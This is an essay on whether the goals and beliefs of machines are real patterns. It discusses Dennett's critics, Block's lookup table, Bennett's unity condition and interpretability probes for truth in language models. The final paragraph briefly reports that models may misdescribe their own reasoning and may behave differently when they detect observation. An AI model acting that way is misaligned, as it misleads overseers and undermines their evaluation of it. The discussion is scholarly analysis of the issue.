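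A further objection is that if having a goal only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, it is not clear why anyone should expect the stance to keep working in circumstances that nobody has observed. This matters because, in many arguments that AI could be dangerous, a system with the wrong goal does harmful things it has never done before. One reply is to count a system as an agent only if the interpretation would also hold in new circumstances, and to study how the system works for reasons to think that it will. Calling a system an agent then means claiming that the pattern in its behaviour is projectible. That claim could be false even if the stance had predicted everything the system had done so far, and it would then be false no matter who made it.

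## Does the test count too many patterns as real?

Critics who call Dennett an instrumentalist think he makes beliefs and goals depend too much on the observer. The opposite worry is that the compression test may be objective but so easy to pass that almost anything counts as a real pattern. The claim that a chess program wants to win might then be true, but no more significant than countless other descriptions of its moves.

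The fullest recent discussion is *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026), a collection that began with a 2022 conference at the Santa Fe Institute. The contributors apply Dennett's idea to physics, biology, economics, linguistics and neural networks, but they do not agree on a test for which patterns are real. One of them, McAllister, argues that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Dennett had meant to answer each chapter but died before he could, co-editor Tyler Millhouse recalls in a University of Arizona College of Information Science interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

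### Any data set is any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister's argument starts from arithmetic. Take any series of measurements, E, and any other series of the same length, A. Subtract A from E and call what is left R. Then

E = A + R

The arithmetic works for every A. Some choices are useful, such as the ellipsoid in the height of the sea, but infinitely many others are series that no scientist would consider.

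McAllister counts a pattern as real if some structure in the world causes it, which makes the pattern evidence of that structure. We know about such structures only through data, so he thinks any difference between real and bogus patterns must show up in the data. He compares this with an argument Einstein made in 1905. Physicists explained the current in a wire one way when a magnet moved past the wire and another way when the wire moved past the magnet. The measurements were the same in both cases, so Einstein concluded that there was only one phenomenon.

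McAllister puts two restrictions on any criterion for real patterns. It must not require us to already know what structures the world contains, and it must not depend on our choices. The second restriction rules out, for example, declaring that only patterns with less than 10 percent noise are real.

McAllister then argues that successful prediction cannot be the criterion for which patterns are real. Suppose two patterns each fit a first data set with 10 percent noise. In a second data set, one again has 10 percent noise and the other has 30. We might say that only the pattern that stayed at 10 percent was projectible. McAllister replies that we have only learned how noisy the other pattern is in the new data, and that calling it bogus for this reason means adopting a noise threshold. He adds that if all of science's observations were combined into one data set, it would contain every pattern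 at some level of noise. We could not use the order in which people had made and checked their predictions to determine which patterns were real.

His argument against short description is different. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P, and nothing causes pattern Q. In one experiment, P gives the shortest description of the data, and the rest of the data comes from other causes in the surroundings. If we change only those other causes until the data lie closer to Q than to P, Q will give the shortest description, even though P is real and Q is bogus.

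McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all are. His positive argument is that because the world causes the whole of every measurement, some set of causes must produce any component we pick out. One scientist may use as evidence what another treats as noise. For example, astronomers used to ignore the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere added to the spectra of stars, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

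McAllister presents this as completing Dennett's idea. But it would seriously undermine the theory of belief, because "the rock wants to roll downhill" would describe a pattern just as real as "the program wants to win" does.

### How many patterns pass?

Most of McAllister's patterns fail Dennett's test. A randomly chosen frame of 900 dots, used as a description of frame D (the bar code with 1 percent noise), will be wrong about roughly half the dots. Stating the random frame takes 900 bits and correcting it takes about 900 more, so the full description is about twice as long as the bit map. Fewer than one in 10²³ of all possible patterns fits a given frame as closely as the bars fit frame E, where a third of the dots differ from the bars.

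McAllister could answer that he is asking which patterns have causes, not which ones save bits. But his positive argument has a gap. If three kilograms of flour and two of sugar are on a kitchen scale, it reads 5. We can also write 5 as 100 − 95, but that doesn't mean anything on the scale weighs 100 kilograms. The causes have to produce the total, but a sum can equal that total without each of its terms having its own cause. We can check this by taking things off the scale. Removing the flour lowers the reading by 3, and nothing we could remove would lower it by 100. This check doesn't assume that we know the causes in advance, since the new reading is just more data.

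Scientists also look for the same thing in different kinds of data. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, his chapter for the 2026 collection, Ladyman gives the example of atoms. The last doubters accepted that atoms exist after very different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms. He thinks the Game of Life is misleading in this respect, because the only evidence of a glider is the cells. In earlier work, McAllister considered agreement between data sets as a criterion and rejected it.

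His ban on noise thresholds is fair when someone has picked an arbitrary figure such as 10 percent, but Dennett's test contains no such figure. A rule that takes 100 bits to state will shorten the description of 900 dots if it gets fewer than about 31 percent of them wrong, and of 9,000 dots if it gets fewer than about 44 percent wrong. These limits follow from the length of the rule and the amount of data. Prediction has a limit too, because Dennett asked only that a projectible pattern do better than chance. If half the dots are black, a pattern with 30 percent noise in new data still beats chance, but one with 50 percent does not.

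The argument about changing the surroundings is weaker than it looks. Suppose we record a ticking clock with traffic in the background, and Q is a tune that nobody played. To make the tune the best description of a new recording, we would have to replace the traffic with sounds that resemble the tune. The tune would be in the recording because we had put it there, so it would no longer be bogus. Chance could produce the same result, but very rarely. Also, to pass Dennett's test, P only has to give a description shorter than the bit map, not the best description. McAllister is right, though, that a cause may leave no detectable pattern in a particular data set, as happened with the bars in frame F.

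Dennett's test is still too easy to pass, because patterns can contain useless additions. For example, frame D can be described as a bar code with ten randomly chosen dots changed. Specifying those dots takes about 76 bits, and correcting the mistakes they introduce takes about 60 more. The description is longer than plain "bar code" but still far shorter than 900 bits. There are about 9 × 10²² ways to choose the ten dots, and practically all of them give a pattern that passes.

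The test can also count too many goals as real. If "it wants to win" shortens the record of a program's games, then so does "it wants to win, except on 29 February", provided the program has played few games on that date. We need a reason to ascribe the first goal and not the second.

### Patterns that add nothing

James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to supply such a reason in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They kept Dennett's two requirements, that a real pattern be projectible and that it carry information more economically than a bit map. They added that a pattern is not real if a physically possible device could calculate the same data from a simpler real pattern, meaning one of lower logical depth.

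The logical depth of a series is the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program. A million alternating digits have little depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits also have little depth, because their shortest program just copies them out. A million digits of pi have more, because a short program must do a lot of calculation to produce them. In the Game of Life, the intentional stance mainly saved calculation, so logical depth comes closer than length to measuring what the stance saved.

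McAllister objects that the phrase "physically possible device" relies on current physics and so assumes that we already know something about the world's structures. He also objects that the added condition leaves at most one real pattern in any data set. Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think that only one structure is at work, so he regards the limit to one pattern as a choice made for convenience.

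The objection about physics is about method. Ladyman and Ross think that metaphysics should start from science, so they would not accept a ban on using it. Ladyman explains that their definition mentions perspectives because the agents who use a theory are part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of themselves in that theory. On this definition, whether a pattern is real depends on what *some* physically possible observer could do, but not on any particular observer's abilities.

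McAllister's other objection depends on how one reads the definition. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, read it as excluding a pattern only if a simpler one is enough to reconstruct the whole data set. On that reading, an oceanographer can keep both the ellipsoid and the hills and valleys in the height of the sea, since neither reproduces all the measurements. They think the definition has the opposite fault of letting in obviously redundant patterns.

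They show this with a data set, D, made from three random strings of 200 megabytes each. Joining the three gives a string A, and writing A twice gives D. The shortest program for D is about 600 megabytes long, because it has to contain A and can then copy it. Another string, Q, consists of the first of the three strings, A1, plus 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits. Nobody who has A1 would learn anything more about D from Q.

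| Pattern | Its length | Length of the shortest program for D, given the pattern | Real for Ladyman and Ross? | Real for Suñé and Martínez? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | Almost nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | Yes | Yes |
| Q (A1 plus noise) | 400 MB | 400 MB | Yes | No |

Q meets the 2007 definition because it carries information about D and no shorter pattern can reproduce the whole of D. It would not help to say that the shorter of two patterns always wins, because a short pattern may tell us about a different part of the data. Suñé and Martínez therefore ask whether Q adds anything to a simpler pattern. They call Q dispensable for the data set D if there is another pattern P such that

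K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

Here K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D given P as input. The equation means that someone who already has P cannot shorten the program by adding Q. The inequality means that P is simpler than Q. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and is not dispensable for that data set.

This removes the bar codes with ten altered dots, since they add nothing to the plain bar code. Many patterns still count as real, including half of A1 and a quarter of it. Jones's and Brown's rules for the dots also both remain, because Brown's is more accurate and Jones's is simpler, so neither makes the other dispensable. By the same reasoning, two conflicting accounts of Ella's beliefs could both be real patterns if each predicted something that the other missed.

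For a machine, the definition gives sensible results in simple cases. "It wants to win" is indispensable to the record of a chess program's games if no simpler description predicts the games equally well. The exception for 29 February is dispensable if it predicts nothing. The program's complete code predicts every move, but it is much longer, so it does not make the goal dispensable. Beliefs and wants are dispensable for a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, because "It always sets 20 degrees" is shorter than any account of what the thermostat believes and wants, and predicts just as much. This gives Abel and colleagues one way to exclude trivial goals, a task they left to the choice of reference frame.

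It can matter whether we measure a description's length or its depth, which is the number of steps needed to get a prediction from it. Some programs are very short but need an enormous calculation to choose a move. Such a program might be shorter than a description of its goals and beliefs, which would make that description dispensable. If we measure depth instead, the description could be indispensable because it leads to a prediction in fewer steps. Suñé and Martínez use length but say that one can substitute depth.

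The observer still chooses the data. Anyone can write a random string twice and so create a data set in which that string is a real pattern. To exclude such tricks, Suñé and Martínez require data from actual research, but they leave open exactly what qualifies. Someone studying a chess computer must also decide whether to record its moves or the speed of its fan. That decision affects which patterns she can find, but once she has made it, whether a goal is indispensable doesn't depend on what she wants.

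### How much interpretation does a pattern need?

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse questions an earlier step in Dennett's argument. Dennett took high-level models, which are much simpler than low-level ones, to be compressed descriptions of a system's detailed behaviour, and inferred that the detail must contain patterns. Millhouse argues that how data scientists work in practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for calling the patterns real.

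A simple description is not always a lossless compression of what it describes. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature, even though the gas may contain 10²³ molecules. Ladyman calls such patterns lossy, because the short description allows only an approximate or probabilistic recovery of what the underlying system does. But some descriptions, such as "bar code with 50 percent noise", are short just because they leave so much out.

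A defender of Dennett can reply that the gas law does compress a record of pressures for anyone who also knows the volumes and temperatures. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes pressure a feature of the molecules and not just of our way of describing them. Millhouse addressed this question about the relation between a system and a model of it in "Really Real Patterns" (2021).

His answer is that the more interpretation we need to find a pattern, the less real it is. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was working at the time, illustrated the danger with a well-known experiment. Researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They wanted to warn neuroscientists how easy it is to read a pattern into a scan.

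Millhouse made this precise by imagining a program that takes a system's physical state as input and outputs the corresponding state of the model. The shorter this program can be, the better the system instantiates the model. In passages that Geometry Matters reproduces, he explains that the program can be short when the physical states that give the same output resemble one another and differ from the rest.

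One could interpret a cooling cup of tea as playing chess by listing its temperatures and assigning a board position to each, but the list would need a new entry for every move. For a chess computer, one only has to say where in its memory the board is and which code stands for each piece, and this works for a game of any length. One could replace the tea's list with a program that plays chess itself and uses the tea as a clock. But that program would have to contain everything needed to play chess, so it would be much longer than the few instructions needed to read the computer's memory.

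*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), an earlier paper by Millhouse, includes another requirement that the tea fails. An interpretation must match each input to the abstract machine with something one could do to the physical system, and what would happen in the machine must have a counterpart in the system. If the opponent had moved her bishop instead of her knight, the computer might have replied differently, but the list doesn't specify what she would have to do to the tea to move her bishop.

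On this account, a machine does not have a goal merely because it can be interpreted as having one, even though any system may be interpretable as an agent. But the criterion does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, in which a machine has the opposite goals and always chooses what it values least, because that interpretation needs only a few more bits.

The criterion could also have the awkward consequence that a person's beliefs are less real than a chess computer's. A program that worked out her beliefs from the state of her neurons might be far longer than one that reads a chess position from the computer's memory. One could avoid this by comparing the program's length with how much behaviour the beliefs explain, but then predictive success would again help decide how real a pattern is.

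Millhouse's account does not need a noise threshold, because a system can instantiate a model to a greater or lesser degree. Observers still choose which models to test. They also choose the programming language used to measure an interpretation's length, though among simple languages this choice matters only when two interpretations are almost equally short.

### Fluids, beliefs and the words for them

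Wallace doubts that any improved list of conditions can settle which patterns are real. His earlier version of the test, which he called Dennett's Criterion, counts a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful, particularly for explanation and prediction. In his chapter for the 2026 collection, he asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist can use all the same patterns just as well without calling any of them real. Ladyman and Ross replaced usefulness with something more objective, but Wallace asks what makes their principle true and how they could settle a disagreement with someone who preferred a slightly different one.

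His solution is a form of structural realism, the view that science tells us about the structure of the world more directly than about the things in it. Physicists express this structure in mathematics, and there may be several ways to put the same mathematics into words. For example, one can say that every point in a fluid has a density, and that we get the mass of a region by adding up the density over it. Or one can start with the masses of regions, and get density by dividing mass by volume for smaller and smaller regions. The two descriptions differ on whether density or mass is basic, but the equations are the same, and physicists do not have to choose between them.

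Wallace then separates two steps in saying that a box of atoms contains a fluid. The first is to show that some quantities calculated from the atoms, such as the density in each region, approximately follow the equations of fluid dynamics. One can then predict how these quantities will change without tracking the atoms. Wallace insists that this step does not depend at all on our purposes, since it is mathematics. The second step is to describe the result in terms of things and their properties, where it is reasonable to choose the most helpful words.

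The first step also gives us a reason to treat McAllister's patterns differently. We can predict a fluid's future density from its present density, pressure, temperature and motion. But if we split a set of measurements into an arbitrary series and a remainder, we usually cannot predict how either part will continue without knowing the other.

Wallace applies the same reasoning to people. If the intentional stance describes someone's behavior fairly reliably, and beliefs and desires are the most helpful terms for that description, then that person has beliefs. Those beliefs exist only at certain scales and in certain circumstances, and the description may fail after brain damage or under LSD. Wallace does not think this makes beliefs second-class, because fluids also exist only at certain scales. A machine could likewise have goals, but only under the conditions in which an account of its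 goals works.

He also thinks language can force us to ask questions that call for more precise answers than the facts support. Biologists can understand viruses without deciding whether they are alive. Whether a very simple chess program really wants to win may be a question of this kind, if the program fits the intentional stance only roughly.

Nobody has equations for belief and desire like those for fluids. Wallace admits that most sciences rely on natural language too deeply for it to be an optional way of presenting their mathematics, and he offers his suggestions about the mind tentatively. So for beliefs and goals, we have the step that depends partly on our purposes but only part of the step that doesn't. Mulder (2024) examines Wallace's use of the criterion in quantum mechanics and finds that it relies on a pragmatic notion of usefulness to pick out some patterns over others. Mulder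 concludes that its justification depends on strong forms of naturalism, roughly the view that philosophers should learn what exists from science. Someone who rejects naturalism could accept all of Wallace's physics and still ask whether goals are real.

A computer program may be an easier case than a person. Its engineers could try to derive an account of its goals from its exact code, which they have, as physicists derived fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms. Wallace believes we have at most "suggestive fragments" of such a derivation for human thought.

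## Does it matter what goes on inside?

Engineers who have a program's code know things about it that nobody could learn by watching it run. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge is relevant to what the program believes and wants. Dennett's 1981 definition of a believer mentions only behaviour. Some critics of such definitions have therefore described systems that behave exactly like a thinking person but, they argue, do not think.

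### A machine that looks up every reply

Block based his example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations are possible in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

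The machine that uses the tape can be very simple. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies will be sensible whatever the judge types.

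Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", where intelligence means the possession of thought or reason. If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We could predict this player's moves from the intentional stance, but they wouldn't be evidence of the player's own intelligence.

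Block's view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours. He claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, are not intelligent. He admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacked.

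In 1983 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case involving a whole body. As Byrne reports it, a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do for each possible history and present stimulus, so the body always behaves as a person would. Peacocke held that it has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

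Byrne found this verdict debatable and thought the Martian setting was misleading. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the body, he argued, our opinion of the body's mental life should not change. It also should not matter whether thinking Martians are behind the scheme. If it did, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians think, but they might be marionettes controlled from Venus, and the Venusians might be controlled from Pluto. Without the distance and the puppeteers, Peacocke's case is much like Block's, with a body in place of a teletype.

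An interpretationist could still agree with Peacocke. Byrne pointed out that we could tell the interpreter facts about a system's insides, such as that it is a hollow shell controlled from Mars, and let these overrule the evidence of its behaviour. But he thought that neither Dennett nor Davidson believed an interpreter needs to look inside anyone's head.

### How big would the table be?

Dennett's 1981 account of belief contains an answer to such cases, although he did not present it as a reply to Block. He argued that his definition looks shallow but severely limits how anyone could build a believer. When designers give a system ten percent more inputs, or ten percent more words to recognise, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. Yet a brain, which is finite, compact and fast, can keep learning almost without limit. Dennett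 concluded that it must use general principles of representation that it can keep extending.

Block considered this kind of objection and supplied figures for it. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

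(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

Block also described a smaller machine that stores just one reply to anything the judge might say at each point. Only the judge's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, but this still leaves 10^750 branches. Allowing the judge five more sentences would make the table 10^75 times as large. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if the builders could store each branch on a single atom, they would run out at the judge's sixth sentence, about six minutes into the test.

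The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated a stricter limit that also accounts for the time communication takes in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). In a blog post about this work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concluded that a memorizing machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most.

Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also thought the machine might be more feasible than it looks. Matter might be infinitely divisible, and the programmers could limit the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. They could also combine a smaller table with conversational tricks, since real people get bored, misread sentences and often reply without much thought.

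Block also argued that anyone who excludes the machine because of its size has already accepted psychologism. If a thinking system must avoid combinatorial explosion, whether it thinks depends partly on how it works inside.

Dennett's view is a form of psychologism if he makes compactness part of his definition of a believer. But he can leave the definition alone and say that, in our universe, only compact systems will ever satisfy it. He then avoids psychologism but has to accept that Block's lookup table would have beliefs if it could exist. In 1981 Dennett said that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, which commits him to this second option. For real machines, the two options give the same results, since nobody will ever build a table that can pass a long test.

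### Can compression exclude the table?

A compression test that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish Aunt Bertha from the lookup-table machine. If they give the same replies, their transcripts are identical, so any pattern in one is also in the other. Longer transcripts within the hour would not help, and neither would asking what each would have said to a different question, because the table covers every question. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the table must also store the timing of each character. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge might notice if the machine did not.

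We could instead apply the test to the machine itself, and require it to be much smaller than a list of everything it would do. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek similarly proposed in the 1990s that a program must be small enough to compress information about the world. Block's machine fails this test because it consists almost entirely of the list. The test naturally extends Dennett's idea, since the list is a kind of bit map of all possible conversations. But, as Block would point out, it is also a requirement about the inside of the machine.

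Millhouse's criterion, that a pattern is less real the more interpretation we need to find it, also counts against the table having beliefs. If Aunt Bertha believes it is raining, that one belief affects what she says about her garden, her washing and her walk. The only thing in the machine that could correspond to it is the machine's current place on the tape, and the places it reaches after different remarks about rain may have nothing in common. To work out Aunt Bertha's beliefs from the machine's state, a program would have to read the conversation so far and interpret it, and that program would do nearly all the processing needed to find them.

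McDermott nevertheless defends the table. He assumes that cognitive scientists may one day write a program that models a human mind. Other software could then turn that program into a table, without programmers having to think up the replies. Software engineers use such transformations to make programs faster, and we do not normally suppose that the faster version does something completely different. McDermott concludes that if we attribute mental states to the original program, we should attribute them to the table too, though it can only keep replying for an hour.

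This removes Block's reason for saying that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but it does not show that the table thinks. The transformation preserves the program's replies, but the dispute is over whether it also preserves the program's beliefs. One could reply that the thinking took place while the software was filling in the table, and that the table only replays the results. McDermott concludes only that we cannot dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

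Block also imagined a computer that doesn't need a huge memory. It calculates the movements of all the particles in your body and uses the results to control a robot. It could simulate a decade with the same equipment as an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations. Block thought that when the robot appeared to do philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles. Dennett has a better answer to this case. The Game of Life computer also only applies one rule to its cells, yet those cells can play chess. A simulation of your particles would likewise contain the organisation of your brain as a higher-level pattern, whereas the table contains only what you would say.

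### Why a thermostat fails

Unlike Block's machine, which has far too much inside it to be a plausible believer, a thermostat seems to have too little. When a thermostat closes a switch, we can say that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Many people feel that something is wrong with this description, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to explain what.

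Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a "unity condition", under which we may use mental terms for a system only if they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat's switch closes whenever the sensor is colder than the setting. This one mechanical statement already covers every episode, so talk of what the thermostat wants does not unify anything.

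Bennett gave the example of a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This creature fails the condition for the same reason. Another animal may get food in many different ways, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. The situations in which it acts have in common only that it can do something in them to get food, and its movements have in common only that they get it food. Each episode may have a chemical explanation, perhaps a deeper one than an explanation in terms of wants and beliefs. But no single chemical explanation covers just these episodes, so the chemical explanations would not show us what the episodes have in common.

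Animals also make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore required only that each situation resemble, to the animal's senses, one in which it could get food. The animal must then move in a way that would probably get it food if the situation were what it seemed.

The condition also helps us decide what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may just want them to climb a tree. Suppose the companions can use the information in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of these uses would help. The information about the leopard would then unify the episodes, because the companions would climb trees in only some of them.

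Bennett's condition fits well with the compression test. A mechanical account of the food-seeking animal needs a separate rule for each way of getting food, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" covers them all. For the thermostat, the mechanical rule is shorter than any account of its beliefs, so its beliefs are dispensable in Suñé and Martínez's sense.

Bennett complained that Dennett often relied on such a condition without making it part of his theory, and so ended up treating thermostats as if they had beliefs. But Dennett had explained in 1981 why a thermostat hardly qualifies as having beliefs. Its supposed beliefs are barely about temperature, because the same device, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye to notice shivering people, an ear so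 that someone could tell it the room was cold, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It could also choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer.

Each improvement makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. It also brings the device closer to meeting Bennett's condition, because no single stimulus now triggers everything the device does to keep the room warm. Both philosophers thought the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree. They disagreed about whether an ordinary thermostat is at the bottom of the scale or, as Bennett thought, not on it at all.

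But the unity condition does not exclude Block's table. We can say that the machine always prints the next sentence on the tape, but we can't predict from this what that sentence will be. Its many remarks about rain belong together because someone who believed it was raining would make them. Bennett could not easily exclude the table on the grounds of its origin either, since he thought we can attribute thoughts and wants to an animal without knowing how it came to be that way. To deny that the table has beliefs, we need a condition on its inner workings.

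### Looking inside a language model

A language model is too small to be Block's table. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking 16 bits, stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. That is far too few to hold even one reply to each of Block's 10^15 possible opening sentences. A model can repeat passages that it memorised in training, but it must compute most of its replies from something much more compact than a table. The calculation does not show what this is. It could be a detailed representation of the world or a huge collection of rules of thumb.

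Engineers can record every number in the model as it runs, which nobody can do with a living brain. They can also restart the model from the same point and give it a different message. This helps with a problem that Byrne raised for interpretationism. Suppose you see a rabbit on a walk, show no sign of having noticed it, and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit ahead, since you would have mentioned it to a hunter if you had met one a moment later, but nothing you did reveals this belief. An interpreter who watches people can't observe everything they would have done, but an engineer can test what a model would have done by restarting it with a message that introduces the hunter.

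Even a complete record of a model's internal states still has to be interpreted. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of unlabeled numbers called activations. Probing is a common way to find out what information they carry. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain how a probe for truth works. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and record the activations in one layer. They then train a separate, much simpler program, the probe, to predict from the activations alone whether each sentence is true. Finally, they test the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

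The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call this direction a truth direction if the probe succeeds.

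In one of the best-known early experiments, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello until it could predict legal next moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it the board. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations to represent a different position, and the model began to predict moves that were legal in the new position. This suggests that the model used the information about the board, which the probe alone could not show because a probe may find information that a model never uses.

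Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe, which is more powerful than a linear one. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The result also shows that experiments can correct this mistake, since one set of labels worked much better than the other. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that all had learned the layout of the board.

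### Why the truth probes failed

Truth is harder to probe for than the position of a disc. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe on affirmative statements, and it predicted well which of them were true. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that the probe did not work on negated statements, so it had not detected truth in general.

Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. They found two relevant directions in the activations. One, G, separates true statements from false ones in general. The other, P, also separates them, but points the opposite way when a statement is negated. In a simplified form, the activations are

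a = m + t·G + t·s·P

where m is an average, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. For affirmative statements, this becomes m + t(G + P), so a probe trained only on them will learn the direction G + P. For negated statements, the activations are m + t(G − P). If we leave out the average, the probe's score for a negated statement is

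t(G + P) · (G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

If G and P are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If P is longer, the probe will systematically classify true statements as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to rely on G instead.

Marks and Tegmark (2024) argued that sufficiently large models have a clear linear representation of truth, and showed that changing it could make a model treat a false statement as true. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that not all models had consistent truth directions, but that more capable models had more consistent ones, especially for negation. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on more complex statements and on question answering. So the early failure on negation is not a general limit on language models. In May 2026, Friedman and Duede still found no consensus on whether language models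 have beliefs.

### What makes an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for calling a representation in a language model a belief. The table lists these conditions, as Friedman and Duede describe them, along with the evidence.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is generally correct where we would expect the system to have true beliefs | Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that large models meet it |
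| Coherence | It fits logically with the system's other representations | Early probes failed on negation, and later ones did better |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects | Later probes succeed on subjects that were not in their training data |
| Use | The system typically relies on it to produce its output | Changing it can affect the output, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear |

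Accuracy and coherence closely resemble two assumptions of the intentional stance, that a system's beliefs are mostly true and that they fit together. Dennett also had a version of the use condition. He held that we first find that the intentional stance works on a system and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. On his view, a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. So researchers who look for beliefs inside a model still use standards of interpretation, but apply them to activations as well as actions.

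The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that interpretability research should aim to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, an approach he called propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough. A model that believes there has been an explosion and one that wants an explosion may both represent explosions, but we should expect them to behave very differently. Chalmers set researchers the challenge of "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time.

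Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can provide this. Their main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, and doubt it at home. What she accepts affects what she does and has to be fairly coherent, so acceptance may satisfy many of the same conditions as belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the state changes.

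They also point out that a probe trained to detect whether a sentence is true might have learned to detect something else, such as whether experts widely believe it. Those two properties match for most sentences, so a high score does not show which one the probe detects.

Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying how models behave in many contexts. They suggest varying a model's training, instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers have to know that birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute. As an example, they cite experiments by Geng and colleagues (2025), in which models changed both their stated opinions and their choices after debating or reading about a topic.

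Friedman and Duede's objection is strong against anyone who would infer a belief from a single probe. It is weaker against Chalmers, who proposed to interpret a system's behaviour as well as its mechanisms. A probe can also help test for acceptance. Suppose researchers raise the stakes of a task and the model starts to act as if a statement were false. If the probe's reading stays the same, the model may still believe the statement and be acting more cautiously. If the reading changes too, acceptance is the better explanation. Friedman and Duede think designing the data for such a test would take serious research, but they do not claim that it is impossible. Behaviour alone also has limits because, as they acknowledge, models' descriptions of their own reasoning are often misleading and a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

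### What would favour Fodor, and what would favour Dennett?

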